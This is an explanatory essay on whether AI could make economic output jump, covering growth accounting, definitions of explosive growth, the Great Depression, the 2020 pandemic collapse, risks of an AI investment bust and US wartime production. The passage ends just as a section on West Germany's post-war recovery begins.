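# How fast general-purpose technologies spread, and whether AI could make economic output jump

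## General-purpose technologies and what would count as an economic jump

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer, and many economists now include artificial intelligence (AI). The older technologies changed how people lived and worked, but decades passed between the first working machines and a visible effect on national output. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether AI will follow the same course or push output up within a few years. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because people use "a jump in growth" to mean several different things.

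### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Gross world product is the same total for the whole world. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which published a report on long-run growth by its researcher Tom Davidson in 2021, explains that adding up the value of everything people buy gives the same total as multiplying the number of people by their average income, because the money buyers spend becomes somebody's income.

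Economists usually adjust GDP for rising prices, which gives real GDP, and often divide it by population, which gives a rough guide to living standards. GDP leaves out the value of what people get for free, because statisticians value things at their market price, which in this case is zero. The Yale economist Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, gives a smartphone's torch, map and weather forecast as examples.

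Output can rise because people work more hours or because each hour yields more. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the measured amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If a bakery buys a third oven for the same ten bakers, it will probably sell more bread per hour of work. Its labour productivity then rises, but its TFP does not, because the extra oven accounts for the gain. If the bakers instead reorganise their work and get more bread from the same ovens in the same hours, TFP rises.

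For a whole economy the sum runs as follows:

growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour + growth of TFP

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about a third in most rich countries. If output and capital both grow by 3% in a year and labour by 1%, capital accounts for 1 percentage point of output growth, labour for about 0.7, and TFP for the remaining 1.3. Nobody observes TFP directly, and Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, recalls an old label for it, the "measure of our ignorance". TFP rises when technology improves, but also when management improves or when firms make fuller use of machines that had been half idle.

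The leftover is nonetheless most of the story. In Jones's figures for American private business, output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from 1948 to 2013, and TFP accounted for 2.0 of those points. (Jones's version of the sum credits TFP with the investment that it calls forth, which makes its part larger than the simple formula would.)

### What makes a technology general-purpose

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave what became the standard definition of a general-purpose technology, as one that spreads to most sectors, keeps improving, and makes further invention easier for those who use it. Electricity meets all three criteria. It spread to factories, homes and streets. Generators and networks improved for decades, and power became cheaper. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) lists further inventions that relied on electricity: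 the electric arc furnace for scrap steel, hydrogen production by electrolysis and, much later, semiconductor chip manufacturing.

Baily and colleagues compare the dynamo, which turns motion into electric current, with the light bulb. Better light made nearly every kind of work safer and easier, so productivity rose as the bulb spread. Once every workplace had bulbs, that gain was complete and growth returned to its earlier rate. The dynamo raised growth for longer because it produced many such gains, which overlapped. Factories had used belts to carry power from a central steam engine to their machines, and replacing the belts with wires and motors saved energy immediately. Wires also let owners rearrange their factories, and each such change led to a new round of gains.

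Their other comparison is the compound microscope, an invention that made research itself more productive. Such a tool can raise growth for as long as the research it improves keeps yielding ideas. They find that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, has the traits of both the dynamo and the microscope. That is a judgement about how much AI may eventually contribute, not how quickly. They are cautious about the pace because economies have taken a long time to absorb comparable technologies in the past.

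The pace of technological change is easier to discuss if invention, product development and diffusion are treated separately. Invention is the discovery that something can work. Product development turns it into something people can buy and rely on. Diffusion is its later spread through the economy. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, and Open Philanthropy dates the electrification of British and American factories and homes from 1880 to 1950. The mobile phone spread faster. The first commercial model, in 1983, cost about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk after ten hours of charging; by 2021 about 3.5 billion people used smartphones. The transformer, a design for language models that made most current generative AI systems possible, was invented in 2017. The chatbot ChatGPT reached the public at the end of 2022, and the diffusion of generative AI is still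 under way.

A sudden advance in one of these stages does not necessarily lead to one in the next. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base much of their case for slow change on this point.

### Two per cent a year

Average income in the United States has grown very steadily. Jones puts GDP per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, in constant dollars, an average increase of about 2% a year. Growth averaged 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% from 1929 to 2007. Within the later period, it was fast after 1950, slower after 1973 and fast again in the late 1990s. But on a chart from 1870 to 2014, only the Great Depression and its aftermath stand out clearly from the trend.

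Electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during those years, but none visibly changed the long-run growth rate. Computing is the most surprising case, because an ordinary desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) raises the question of whether anyone who knew in 1970 what was coming would have forecast another half-century of 2% growth.

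The steadiness of US growth at about 2% a year is the strongest single fact supporting those who expect AI to make no great difference to growth. It has two possible explanations. A new technology, however impressive, may be too small relative to the rest of the economy to change overall growth. Or, as Jones (2026) suggests in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, great inventions such as electricity and the computer may have kept growth from slowing. The data fit both explanations, because nobody can observe an America that went without those inventions. If the second is right, AI might be the next such invention and keep growth at about 2% for a few more decades. Neither explanation covers a technology that could take over most human work, because the historical record contains no such technology.

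The record of constant growth is also short. Jones estimates that income per person in Western Europe and the United States only doubled between the year 1 and 1820, from roughly $600 to $1,200. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) treat constant growth as a recent anomaly. The Industrial Revolution broke the older pattern, and they see no reason to rule out another acceleration.

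The Industrial Revolution is a weak precedent for an abrupt change, though. Growth in income per person in those same countries averaged 0.15% a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.24% from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94% from 1900 to 2006. This acceleration, the largest in modern economic history, took most of a century, and someone living through any one decade of it would have had trouble noticing it.

### Three meanings of a jump

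An economic jump is a change in output within a few years that is far outside the economy's normal range. Between 1950 and 2007, average annual growth in US output per person stayed between about 1.7% and 2.6% in each of Jones's sub-periods, so a few years at 6% or 8% would clearly qualify. People who predict a jump from AI may mean a quick rise in the level of output, a lasting increase in its growth rate, or explosive growth.

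A level gain is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate. Whether a level gain of a given size counts as a jump depends on how fast the technology spreads. Suppose a technology makes an economy 20% more productive once every firm has adopted it. If adoption takes forty years, the technology adds a little under half a percentage point to annual growth, and few people would notice it in the statistics. If adoption takes five years, it adds nearly four points a year, which would be widely noticed.

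A lasting break in the growth rate can be much harder to see at first. An economy that moves from 2% to 3% growth is only a tenth richer after ten years than it would have been, although after seventy years it is about twice as rich. Early on, it is also hard to tell from the data whether faster growth will last or will end once output reaches a higher level. American output per hour grew by 1.6% a year in the early 1990s and by 3.0% a year from 1995 to 2000, as firms bought computers and went online, and some observers thought the change was permanent. From 2007 to 2013 the rate was 1.7%. The financial crisis explains much of that fall, but total factor productivity growth had also weakened, by some estimates from as early as 2003.

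Explosive growth means growth of about 30% a year or more. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy applies that figure to gross world product, which has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, a tenth of that rate. Electrification would have taken seven years instead of seventy at ten times the pace. An economy growing at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling takes 35 years at 2% growth and about 2.6 years at 30%.

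Theorists also consider growth rates above 30%. In an earlier version of their review, Trammell and Korinek distinguish between a permanently higher growth rate, a rate that keeps rising without bound, and a rate that rises so fast that output becomes infinite at a finite date. Certain equations produce the third case, though physical limits would prevent it in reality. It still shows that nothing inside the model slows growth down.

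In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed asking whether world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano expected that it would, and called this a "slow takeoff". Despite the name, doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, far beyond anything in the modern record of the world economy. The test distinguishes rapid growth with a build-up, during which governments and firms could see what was happening, from a jump without one.

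AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies the same rule to the past, looking for times when world output doubled without having previously doubled within a period at most four times as long. It finds only two candidates. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. Estimates of world output for such early dates are little better than guesses, so these two cases are weak evidence. The absence of the Industrial Revolution from the list matters more, because the figures for that period are far better.

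Nordhaus defines an economic singularity by its cause as well as its growth rate. Computing and AI cross some boundary, after which growth accelerates sharply as "an ever-accelerating pace of improvements cascade through the economy". He set the threshold at growth of 20% a year and identified signs that should appear beforehand, such as faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for the owners of capital, and a rising share of computers and software in the capital stock. On American data up to about 2014, five of his seven tests were negative. The two positive ones concerned the shares of capital and of information capital, and extending their trends put the threshold roughly a century or more away. Extending past trends is a poor way to date a process that accelerates, so his list of signs has held up better than the date. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic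 singularity* now follows twelve indicators, three of them from Nordhaus, and in 2026 reports no decisive evidence of a takeoff.

| Annual growth | Time to double | Output after ten years (start = 1) | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 | US income per person since 1870 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 | World output since 1900 |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 | The four-year doubling in Christiano's test |
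| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 | Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | Explosive growth |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 | The one-year doubling in Christiano's test |

### From capability to output

AI capability has advanced abruptly. Baily and colleagues describe researchers having to devise harder tests as generative AI matched human performance on one task after another, and in February 2026 Jones reported that a model had done better than any human on the two-hour coding exam of its developer, Anthropic. Forecasts of how this will affect output differ widely, even within a single study. In the modest scenario of Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and GDP grows by 15% a year. For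 capable AI to enlarge the economy, firms have to find uses for it and rearrange their work around it, builders have to supply the chips and electricity, and laws and professions have to accommodate it. Some tasks may also remain beyond AI and hold back the rest. Similar obstacles held up electricity for half a century, and the dispute is over how many of them constrain AI, which can do some of the work of removing them.

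## Why output can fall quickly: the Great Depression and other contractions

American output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933. No technology disappeared, and the country kept nearly all its factories, farms and workers, but it used them much less. The episode shows that an economy can leave its trend within a few years. To judge whether a powerful technology could raise output just as fast, we have to distinguish changes in how much an economy uses its resources from changes in how much it can produce with them.

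### Output and idle capacity

In the growth formula of the previous section, TFP mixes changes in technology with changes in how fully firms use their machines. A fuller version separates the two:

output = A × (u × K)^α × (v × L)^(1 − α)

A is technical efficiency, the methods and knowledge available. K is the stock of buildings and machines, L is the number of hours people are willing to work, and α is again about a third. The new terms, u and v, are the shares of capital and labour in use, which together make up capacity utilisation. If both fall from 95% to 75%, output falls by 21%, even though A, K and L have not changed. Potential output is what the economy would produce with u and v at their normal levels.

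TFP figures from the middle of a slump are therefore poor evidence about technology.

### The contraction of 1929 to 1933

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has estimated real output for every year since 1929. The table takes these estimates from *Real Gross Domestic Product*, the copy of the series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. The price and unemployment figures come from a textbook chapter, *What Happened during the Great Depression?*, and the bank failure figures come from Bernanke (1983), *Non-Monetary Effects of the Financial Crisis*.

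| Year | Change in real output | Change in prices | Unemployment rate | Share of banks failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | – | 0.0% | 3.2% | – |
| 1930 | −8.5% | −2.0% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1931 | −6.4% | −9.3% | 16.3% | 10.5% |
| 1932 | −12.9% | −9.1% | 24.1% | 7.8% |
| 1933 | −1.2% | −6.3% | 25.2% | 12.9% |

Together, the four falls reduced output by 26%. Idle workers and machines can account for most of this. The share of the workforce with a job fell from 96.8% to 74.8%, a drop of 23%. If the use of machines fell by the same proportion, the formula gives a 23% fall in output. Shorter hours for those who kept their jobs would explain much of the rest.

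The unemployment figures are less reliable than they look. The Richmond Fed notes that the government's regular survey began only in 1940, and the economist Stanley Lebergott estimated the earlier figures from census data, industry records and state reports. The true swings may have been somewhat smaller. Darby, in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, found a larger error in the later years, because the standard figures count people on federal work programmes as unemployed. Correcting this lowers the unemployment rate for 1934 to 1941 by 4 to 7 percentage points but barely changes the figures for the collapse itself.

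### Money, banks and credit

In their 1963 history of American money, Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the depth of the Depression mainly on a shrinking money supply. Most money is bank deposits. Banks promise to repay deposits on demand but lend most of the money out for long periods, so no bank can repay everyone at once. If depositors fear that a bank will fail and rush to withdraw their money, the bank has to sell assets quickly at a loss, which can cause it to fail.

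Runs also shrink the money supply through the banks that survive. Let c be the cash people hold per dollar of deposits, and r the reserves banks keep per dollar of deposits. The money supply equals the monetary base (cash plus bank reserves) multiplied by (1 + c) ÷ (c + r). With c at 0.2 and r at 0.1, the multiplier is 4, close to the actual American figure in 1929. If nervous depositors raise c to 0.3 and nervous bankers raise r to 0.15, the multiplier drops to 2.9. The money supply then falls by more than a quarter, even if the monetary base stays the same. The actual fall was about a third, according to Shortform's *The Federal Reserve*, a summary of Friedman's argument.

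Earlier panics had done less damage because groups of city banks, known as clearinghouses, jointly suspended withdrawals until the fear passed. After Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, the clearinghouses left that job to the central bank, which did not do it. Law & Liberty's *Causes of the Great Depression* reports that more than 9,000 American banks failed from 1929 to 1933.

The economist Peter Temin objected in 1976 that causation ran largely the other way. He argued that people cut their spending in 1930 for other reasons, and that the money supply shrank because a poorer economy needed less money. The order of events favours Friedman and Schwartz for the later stages, though it doesn't explain why the recession began in 1929. As Bernanke points out, the 1929–30 downturn was no worse than the one in 1920–22 until the first banking crisis, in November and December 1930. What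 had seemed to be the start of a recovery then stalled. Output fell again as banks began to fail in mid-1931, and both the economy and the banks reached their lowest point in March 1933.

Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, doubted that the money supply shrank enough to explain the whole fall in output, and he added disrupted lending as a second cause. Banks know which of their small borrowers are reliable. When a bank closes, or stops lending to protect itself from a run, that knowledge is lost, and a creditworthy farmer or shopkeeper may find no other lender. Large companies could sell bonds or draw on their own funds. Company losses fit this explanation. Companies with more than $50 million in assets stayed profitable as a group throughout the Depression, while those with $50,000 or less lost a third of their capital in 1932 alone. But small firms might have suffered more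 in any deep slump, so this pattern doesn't show how much of the damage came from lost credit.

### Debt, falling prices and gold

In *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933), Irving Fisher described how heavy debts can turn a loss of confidence into a depression. When heavily indebted firms and households, or their lenders, take fright, borrowers sell goods and assets to repay their loans. The repayments cancel bank deposits, which shrinks the money supply, and prices fall. Debts do not fall with prices, so profits and net worth shrink, firms cut output and jobs, and worried people hoard cash. Prices then fall further, so borrowers owe more in real terms even though they have repaid part of their debts.

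Fisher estimated that Americans had reduced their debts by 20% by March 1933, but that each dollar bought 75% more, so the real burden of debt had risen by 40% (0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4). He used wholesale commodity prices, which fell unusually far. By the broader price measure behind the table, a dollar bought only about a third more, and real debt rose by about 6%. But borrowers repay out of income, and output in current dollars fell by 45% over the four years, according to FRED's *Average of GDP and GDI, current dollars*. With debts down 20% and incomes down 45%, the ratio of debt to income rose by nearly half, which supports Fisher's conclusion despite the weakness of his price index. Bernanke cites an estimate that debt payments rose from 9% of national income in 1929 to almost 20% in 1932–33. At the start of 1933, the owners of 45% of American farms were behind on their payments.

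Falling prices had done much less harm a decade earlier. Prices fell by about 15% from 1920 to 1922 without mass insolvency, and Bernanke attributes the difference to the borrowing in between. Urban mortgage debt, for example, grew from $11 billion in 1920 to $27 billion in 1929. This supports Fisher's view that heavy debt and deflation do the most damage together.

The gold standard spread the contraction between countries. A country on gold promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of the metal, so its central bank could not create money freely. *The Macroeconomics of the Great Depression* (Bernanke, 1994) describes how the Federal Reserve tightened policy in 1928 to restrain share speculation. The American monetary base then shrank by about 6% in two years, although the country's gold reserves grew by more than 10%. Gold flowed into the United States and France, and other countries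 had to tighten too to protect their reserves. The failure of Austria's largest bank in May 1931 set off runs on banks and currencies across Europe. Central banks facing both had no good option, because they needed to loosen policy to save the banks and tighten it to defend the currency.

The money supply shrank even though the world's stock of monetary gold kept growing, because each ounce of gold supported less money once people stopped trusting banks and exchange rates. Bernanke suggests that the same gold could support either a large or a small money supply, depending on confidence, and that both outcomes were stable. Expectations can shift from one outcome to the other in weeks.

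Comparing countries also largely settles the dispute with Temin. Governments left the gold standard at different times, often for political reasons, and those that left early recovered sooner. No country recovered strongly while it stayed on gold. It is still unexplained why wages did not fall faster with so many people out of work, since cheaper labour would have given employers a reason to hire.

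### Productivity in the 1930s

The economic historian Alexander Field (2003) argues in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* that American technology advanced faster in the Depression years than in any comparable period. Field compares years of high employment so that idle capacity doesn't distort the measurement. Earlier work compared 1929 with 1937, when 14% of the workforce was still unemployed, and found that total factor productivity (TFP) grew 1.6% a year. From 1929 to 1941, it grew 2.3% a year, compared with 2.0% in the 1920s. War production cannot explain much of this growth, because by the end of 1941 the government had spent only 2.5% of what it would spend on the military from 1941 to 1945.

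Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, reports that output was 41% higher in 1941 than in 1929, though private firms were using hardly any more labour and capital. Field attributes this growth to factories finishing their conversion to electric power, companies expanding their research, and governments building roads, bridges, dams and airports.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, dispute the ranking. They allow for the rising education of workers within each occupation, which Field's data leave out, and get growth of 1.86% a year for 1929 to 1941, below their figures of 1.98% for 1948 to 1960 and 2.21% for 1960 to 1973. That is still fast growth, so on either estimate the country's technical capacity rose over a period in which its output had collapsed.

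Twelve-year averages don't show what happened during the worst four years, but research employment gives a better view of them. According to Field, manufacturers employed 73% more research scientists and engineers in 1933 than in 1929, while employment in other occupations collapsed.

### The collapse of 2020

The pandemic caused a much faster fall. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2020) reported that real GDP shrank at an annual rate of 31.4% in the second quarter of 2020, after 5.0% in the first. An annual rate is how much GDP would change if it kept changing at the same pace for a year, so the actual fall in the second quarter was about 9%. Output was then 10.1% below its late 2019 peak, according to Haver Analytics' *Small upward revision to GDP still leaves Q2 with record quarterly decline*. In the worst quarter of the 2007–09 recession, GDP shrank at an annual rate of 8.4%, according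 to the Washington Examiner's *Second-quarter GDP revised up slightly to 31.4% contraction* (2020).

Governments had ordered people to stay home, and the fall in output came almost entirely in March and April. Retail sales and industrial production were rising again by May. In *US economy remains resilient despite historic contraction in second quarter*, the Trump White House cited an early University of Pennsylvania estimate that the CARES Act, the main relief law, had made the second-quarter contraction 7 percentage points smaller. The White House had reason to favor a flattering estimate of its own policy, but few economists doubt that the payments helped households and firms survive the closures.

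US output fell by 2.2% in 2020 as a whole and rose by 6.1% in 2021. That growth was far above the American norm, but it only returned the economy to roughly its old path. Output in 2021 was 3.8% higher than in 2019, an increase of a little under 2% a year.

### Whether a fast fall implies a fast rise

Both episodes undermine the idea that something holds output close to its trend. But they are weak evidence that output could rise quickly, because utilisation can fall far below normal but cannot rise far above it. In 1929, finding work for every unemployed person would have added only 2 or 3% to output. To grow further, an economy needs more labour, more capital or better methods. With α at one third, raising output by 20% through capital alone would take 73% more capital.

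Stopping production also takes less coordination than expanding it. A car factory halts when one supplier fails to deliver a part, but a new factory cannot open until it has its building, machines, power, staff and all its suppliers.

The largest annual rise in American GDP from 1930 to 2025 was 18.9%, compared with a largest fall of 12.9%, according to DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (GDP)*. But that rise came in 1942, when the country still had idle workers and the government was buying weapons on a vast scale. A slump makes a fast rebound possible, and the rebound can be about as large as the slump. To cause a jump in an economy already near full employment, AI would have to raise A or K quickly, or replace L, and the Depression is no guide to whether it can.

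### A reversal of AI investment

AI could more easily cause a sudden fall in output than a sudden rise, because a fall requires no new capacity. Fisher thought that excessive debt most often began with a new invention that promised unusual profits, and that the promise was usually real before speculators exaggerated it.

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, warned that the AI boom could cause a contraction. *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the BIS compared AI spending with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s and the dot-com boom of the 1990s. In *“央行中的央行”拉响AI泡沫警报*, a Chinese news report, 许 (Xu) describes the sequence the BIS feared. Returns would disappoint, investors would withdraw funding, and more than $1 trillion of planned and completed spending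 by five companies would give way to a long investment slump. Builders and chip makers would lose orders. Share prices would fall, and households would spend less because they hold more shares relative to their income than in earlier booms.

The direct effect alone could be noticeable. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) cites estimates that AI investment contributed around one percentage point to American growth in 2025, when the economy grew by 2.1%. If that investment stopped growing, that contribution would disappear. If it fell by as much as it had risen, it would subtract about a point and leave growth close to zero.

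A deeper fall would need heavy borrowing. After the dot-com crash, which hurt shareholders most, American output still grew by 1.0% in 2001. In 2009, after a mortgage debt crisis had damaged the banks, it shrank by 2.6%. The railway boom before 1873 was closer to the mortgage case. Railway companies could not sell all their bonds, many went bankrupt, and one of New York's largest banks failed with them.

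Parts of the AI boom have some of these traits. *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (Wu, 2026) reports that the BIS found much of the money comes through private credit, meaning loans from investment funds, which regulators supervise only loosely. *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026) adds two concerns. One is circular financing, such as when a chip maker invests in a customer that spends the money on its chips. The other is that borrowers have pledged assets to lenders without clearly disclosing it, so outsiders cannot tell who would bear the losses.

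There is also evidence against a general collapse. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) note that the chip maker Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in one quarter, and that households have not borrowed to join the boom as they did before the housing crash. They see the danger in highly valued model developers, application firms with thin profits and speculative data centres. EconoFact describes a milder outcome, in which AI companies fail to earn back their investment while the firms that use AI keep the benefits.

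Central banks can respond with lower interest rates and emergency loans, and the gold standard no longer limits how much money they can create. That makes another contraction like that of 1929–33 unlikely. An ordinary recession is still possible, since rate cuts take time to work and firms with too much debt may not want to borrow at any rate. Emergency lending to banks might also be slow to reach the private funds. In mid-2026, the BIS was also worried about weak public finances and inflation from an energy shock, which would both make a large response harder.

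### Lost wages and weak demand

AI might also reduce demand by working well enough for firms to replace many well-paid workers within a year or two. Those workers would spend less, so other firms would lose sales and lay off staff, and output would fall even though the economy could produce more than before.

The weak point of this argument is that firms either pass the wages they save on to customers through lower prices or keep them as profit. If they keep the money, demand falls only if the owners spend and invest less of it than the workers would have. In a hypothetical case where 5% of national income moves from workers who spend 95% of what they receive to owners who spend 60%, consumption drops by 1.75% of national income. If the owners invest the difference in new data centres, total demand does not drop. A slump therefore requires large and rapid job losses, owners who save much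 of their gains, and too little new investment to absorb those savings. It is most plausible if an investment bust happens at the same time.

Here too, central banks can lower interest rates to encourage other spending, and if rates reach zero, governments can send people money, as they did in 2020. The cause of that slump was obvious, and most people could expect to return to work when the pandemic closures ended. Workers displaced by AI might not get their old jobs back, so the support would have to last much longer. Legislators might also be slower to agree on it if job losses built up one occupation at a time.

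## Why output has sometimes risen quickly: recovery, war production and post-war booms

Output has risen quickly when economies recovered from slumps, governments mobilised for war, defeated countries rebuilt, poorer countries adopted foreign technology, or a small country struck oil. These cases differ in which part of the growth formula changed: technical efficiency (A), the stock of capital (K), the supply of labour (L), or the shares of capital and labour in use (u and v).

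### The American recovery of 1933 to 1937

US output grew by 10.8% in 1934, 8.9% in 1935, 12.9% in 1936 and 5.1% in 1937, according to DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*. It rose by 43% over those four years, but in 1937 it was only about 5% higher than in 1929.

Part of the rise came from putting unemployed workers and idle machines back to work. The share of the workforce with a job rose from about 75% to 86%. If the use of machines rose in the same proportion, the two increases together would raise output by about 15%, roughly a third of the actual rise. A growing workforce and the better methods that Field describes probably account for much of the rest, and machines may have come back into use faster than workers.

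Something has to bring idle workers back to work, and economists disagree about what did so in the 1930s. Romer (1991), in *What Ended the Great Depression?*, attributes nearly all of the recovery to the money supply, which grew by almost 10% a year from 1933 to 1937. Gold flowed in because the government had devalued the dollar against it in 1933, and more arrived after 1935 as investors grew worried about European politics. The extra money lowered inflation-adjusted interest rates, and people spent more on buildings, machinery and durable goods.

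To estimate the effect, Romer used two recessions, in 1921 and 1938, that followed a sharp tightening of both monetary and fiscal policy. She argues that officials had tightened for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. Each recession gives one equation:

change in output relative to normal = a × change in monetary policy + b × change in the budget balance

Two equations are enough to solve for a and b. Applied to the recovery, these values imply that output in 1937 would have been about 25% lower if money had grown at its historical average rate, and that budget deficits made little difference. Two recessions are limited evidence for such a large claim, and Romer acknowledges that her method overstates the effect of policy if anything other than policy contributed to those recessions. Other economists attribute much more of the recovery to federal deficits.

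Both sides attribute the recovery to spending, and the 1938 recession supports that explanation. The Federal Reserve had doubled the reserves that banks had to hold, the Treasury had stopped new gold from adding to the money supply, and workers had begun paying Social Security taxes. Output fell by 3.3% and wholesale prices fell by 9.4%. The fall in prices fits a drop in spending much better than a loss of productive capacity.

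In the older data that Romer used, output in 1937 was still 26% below the path it would have followed at its mid-1920s growth rate, and it did not return to that path until 1942. The economy could grow by 9% a year because output had fallen so far below that path.

### American war production

Growth then sped up further. According to FRED, output rose by 17.7% in 1941, 18.9% in 1942 and 17.0% in 1943, and by 1944 it was 77% higher than in 1940. The government bought much of this output. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) reports that government purchases grew from 9% of GDP at the start of the war to 44% in 1945.

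The unemployed were only part of the new labour. The United States was already close to full employment when it entered the war in December 1941, and most of the expansion was still to come. Higgs gives the figures in *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992). The armed forces grew by almost 11 million people between 1940 and 1944, while unemployment fell by at most 7.5 million. Teenagers left school, women who had not had paid jobs took them, and older people came out of retirement. The average working week in manufacturing rose from 38.1 hours to 45.2, and coal miners' hours rose by more than half. Injuries per hour worked in manufacturing rose by over 30% in three years.

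We can roughly estimate how much of the boom this explains. On Higgs's figures, the number of people at work or in uniform grew by a little over a third. If average hours across the economy rose by a tenth, and the use of plant and machinery grew in step with total hours, output would rise by about half. That leaves a further gain of nearly a fifth to be explained by better methods, the movement of people into better-paid war work, and errors in how statisticians valued weapons.

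The government also financed two-thirds of the investment in factories and equipment between mid-1940 and mid-1945. For 1942 to 1945, Higgs (2004), in *Wartime Socialization of Investment*, puts net government investment at $99.4 billion and net private investment at minus $6.2 billion, so private firms did not invest enough to replace what wore out. Higgs argues that most of the government's investment was worth little after the war.

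Officials freed resources for war production by suppressing civilian production. They stopped the manufacture of new cars, rationed petrol and tyres, controlled prices and decided which factories got scarce materials. A peacetime government could hardly impose such measures, and private companies have to outbid other users for steel, electricity and workers.

### Learning in shipyards and aircraft plants

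War factories also became more efficient as they gained experience. Economists describe this with a learning curve:

hours per unit = hours for the first unit × (units built so far)^(−b)

If b is 0.32, each doubling of the total built cuts the hours per ship by 20%. The tenth ship then takes about half as many hours as the first, and the hundredth a little under a quarter. Hours fall quickly at the start of a production run and more slowly later, because each doubling takes twice as many additional ships as the one before.

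The standard example is the Liberty ship, a simple cargo vessel that American yards built in large numbers. Output per worker rose so fast that the yards became a textbook case of learning by doing. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) used National Archives records of the yards' investment and the quality of their ships. The estimated rate of learning changed markedly once Thompson allowed for new equipment, so some of the apparent learning was the effect of extra capital. The quality records also suggested that part of the gain came from building worse ships.

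Aircraft provide better evidence, because Ilzetzki could separate the effect of orders from the effect of efficiency. The military tended to give orders to the plants it expected to deliver fastest, so plants with more orders would tend to be more productive even if the orders had not made them so. But the mix of bombers and fighters it wanted depended on strategy, and when it wanted more bombers, bomber plants became busier whatever their efficiency. Ilzetzki therefore measured the demand on each production line by the output of all the other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. The data cover 61 plants and 83 models, and include the hours of direct labour in the last plane each line delivered every month.

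For each additional 1% of demand, the average plant's total factor productivity (TFP) rose by about a third of a percent, after adjusting for how hard the plant was running its machines. The effect was 60 to 100% larger in plants that were already near capacity at the start of the war. Ilzetzki argues that overtime and extra shifts become increasingly expensive, so a plant that cannot easily add them has more reason to find better methods. Busy plants sent more work to subcontractors and held down absenteeism. They also seem to have been quicker to replace near-handmade production with production lines and interchangeable parts.

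This is good evidence that A rose during the war and that heavy demand can raise it, but it is weaker evidence about a whole economy. Aircraft making was a young industry, whose average plant dated from 1934, and it was adopting methods that car makers had used for decades. Even at its peak, aircraft procurement was about a tenth of pre-war GDP.

The US aircraft industry surprised expert forecasters. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes, and the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them. In 1944 alone, the country built about twice that many.

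### What wartime GDP measured

Higgs objects to calling the war years prosperous. GDP counts a tank at the price the government paid for it, which was not set in a market where buyers could choose, and tanks do not raise anyone's standard of living. Higgs found that output excluding all military spending fell by 14% between 1941 and 1943. Consumption per person, adjusted with a price index that allows for hidden inflation, fell by 6% over the same two years, and that figure does not account for queues, overcrowded housing and the many things people could not buy.

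In 1946, measured GDP fell by 11.6%, one of the largest falls on record and nearly as large as the one in 1932. Yet Higgs's series, which excludes military spending, rose by 27%, and consumption per person rose by 18%. The government had stopped buying weapons, and factories had gone back to making cars and refrigerators. Three older series put the fall in GDP at 9%, 12% and 19%.

Higgs is clearly right about living standards, but the production boom was real, since American factories built 297,000 planes and 86,000 tanks in five years. The war shows that an economy can expand a chosen kind of output very quickly if it gives up much else, though not that living standards can rise by 18% a year.

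The return to peacetime production was in some ways more impressive than the wartime build-up. The share of the US labour force in the military or in defence work dropped from 39% in the 1945 fiscal year to 9% in the next, and unemployment stayed below 3%. Nearly a third of workers changed what they were producing in about a year. But most went back to products, and often to jobs, that had existed in the country before the war.

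The swings in output during the Depression and the war largely average out over a longer period. Output grew by 3.5% a year from 1929 to 1950 and by 3.4% a year from 1950 to 2007.

### West Germany's recovery

West Germany's economy grew by nearly 8% a year in the 1950s, and living standards doubled in a decade. Germans call this the *Wirtschaftswunder*, or economic miracle. Popular accounts often trace it to June 1948, when the western occupation authorities replaced the old currency with the Deutsche Mark and the economic administrator Ludwig Erhard lifted many price controls.

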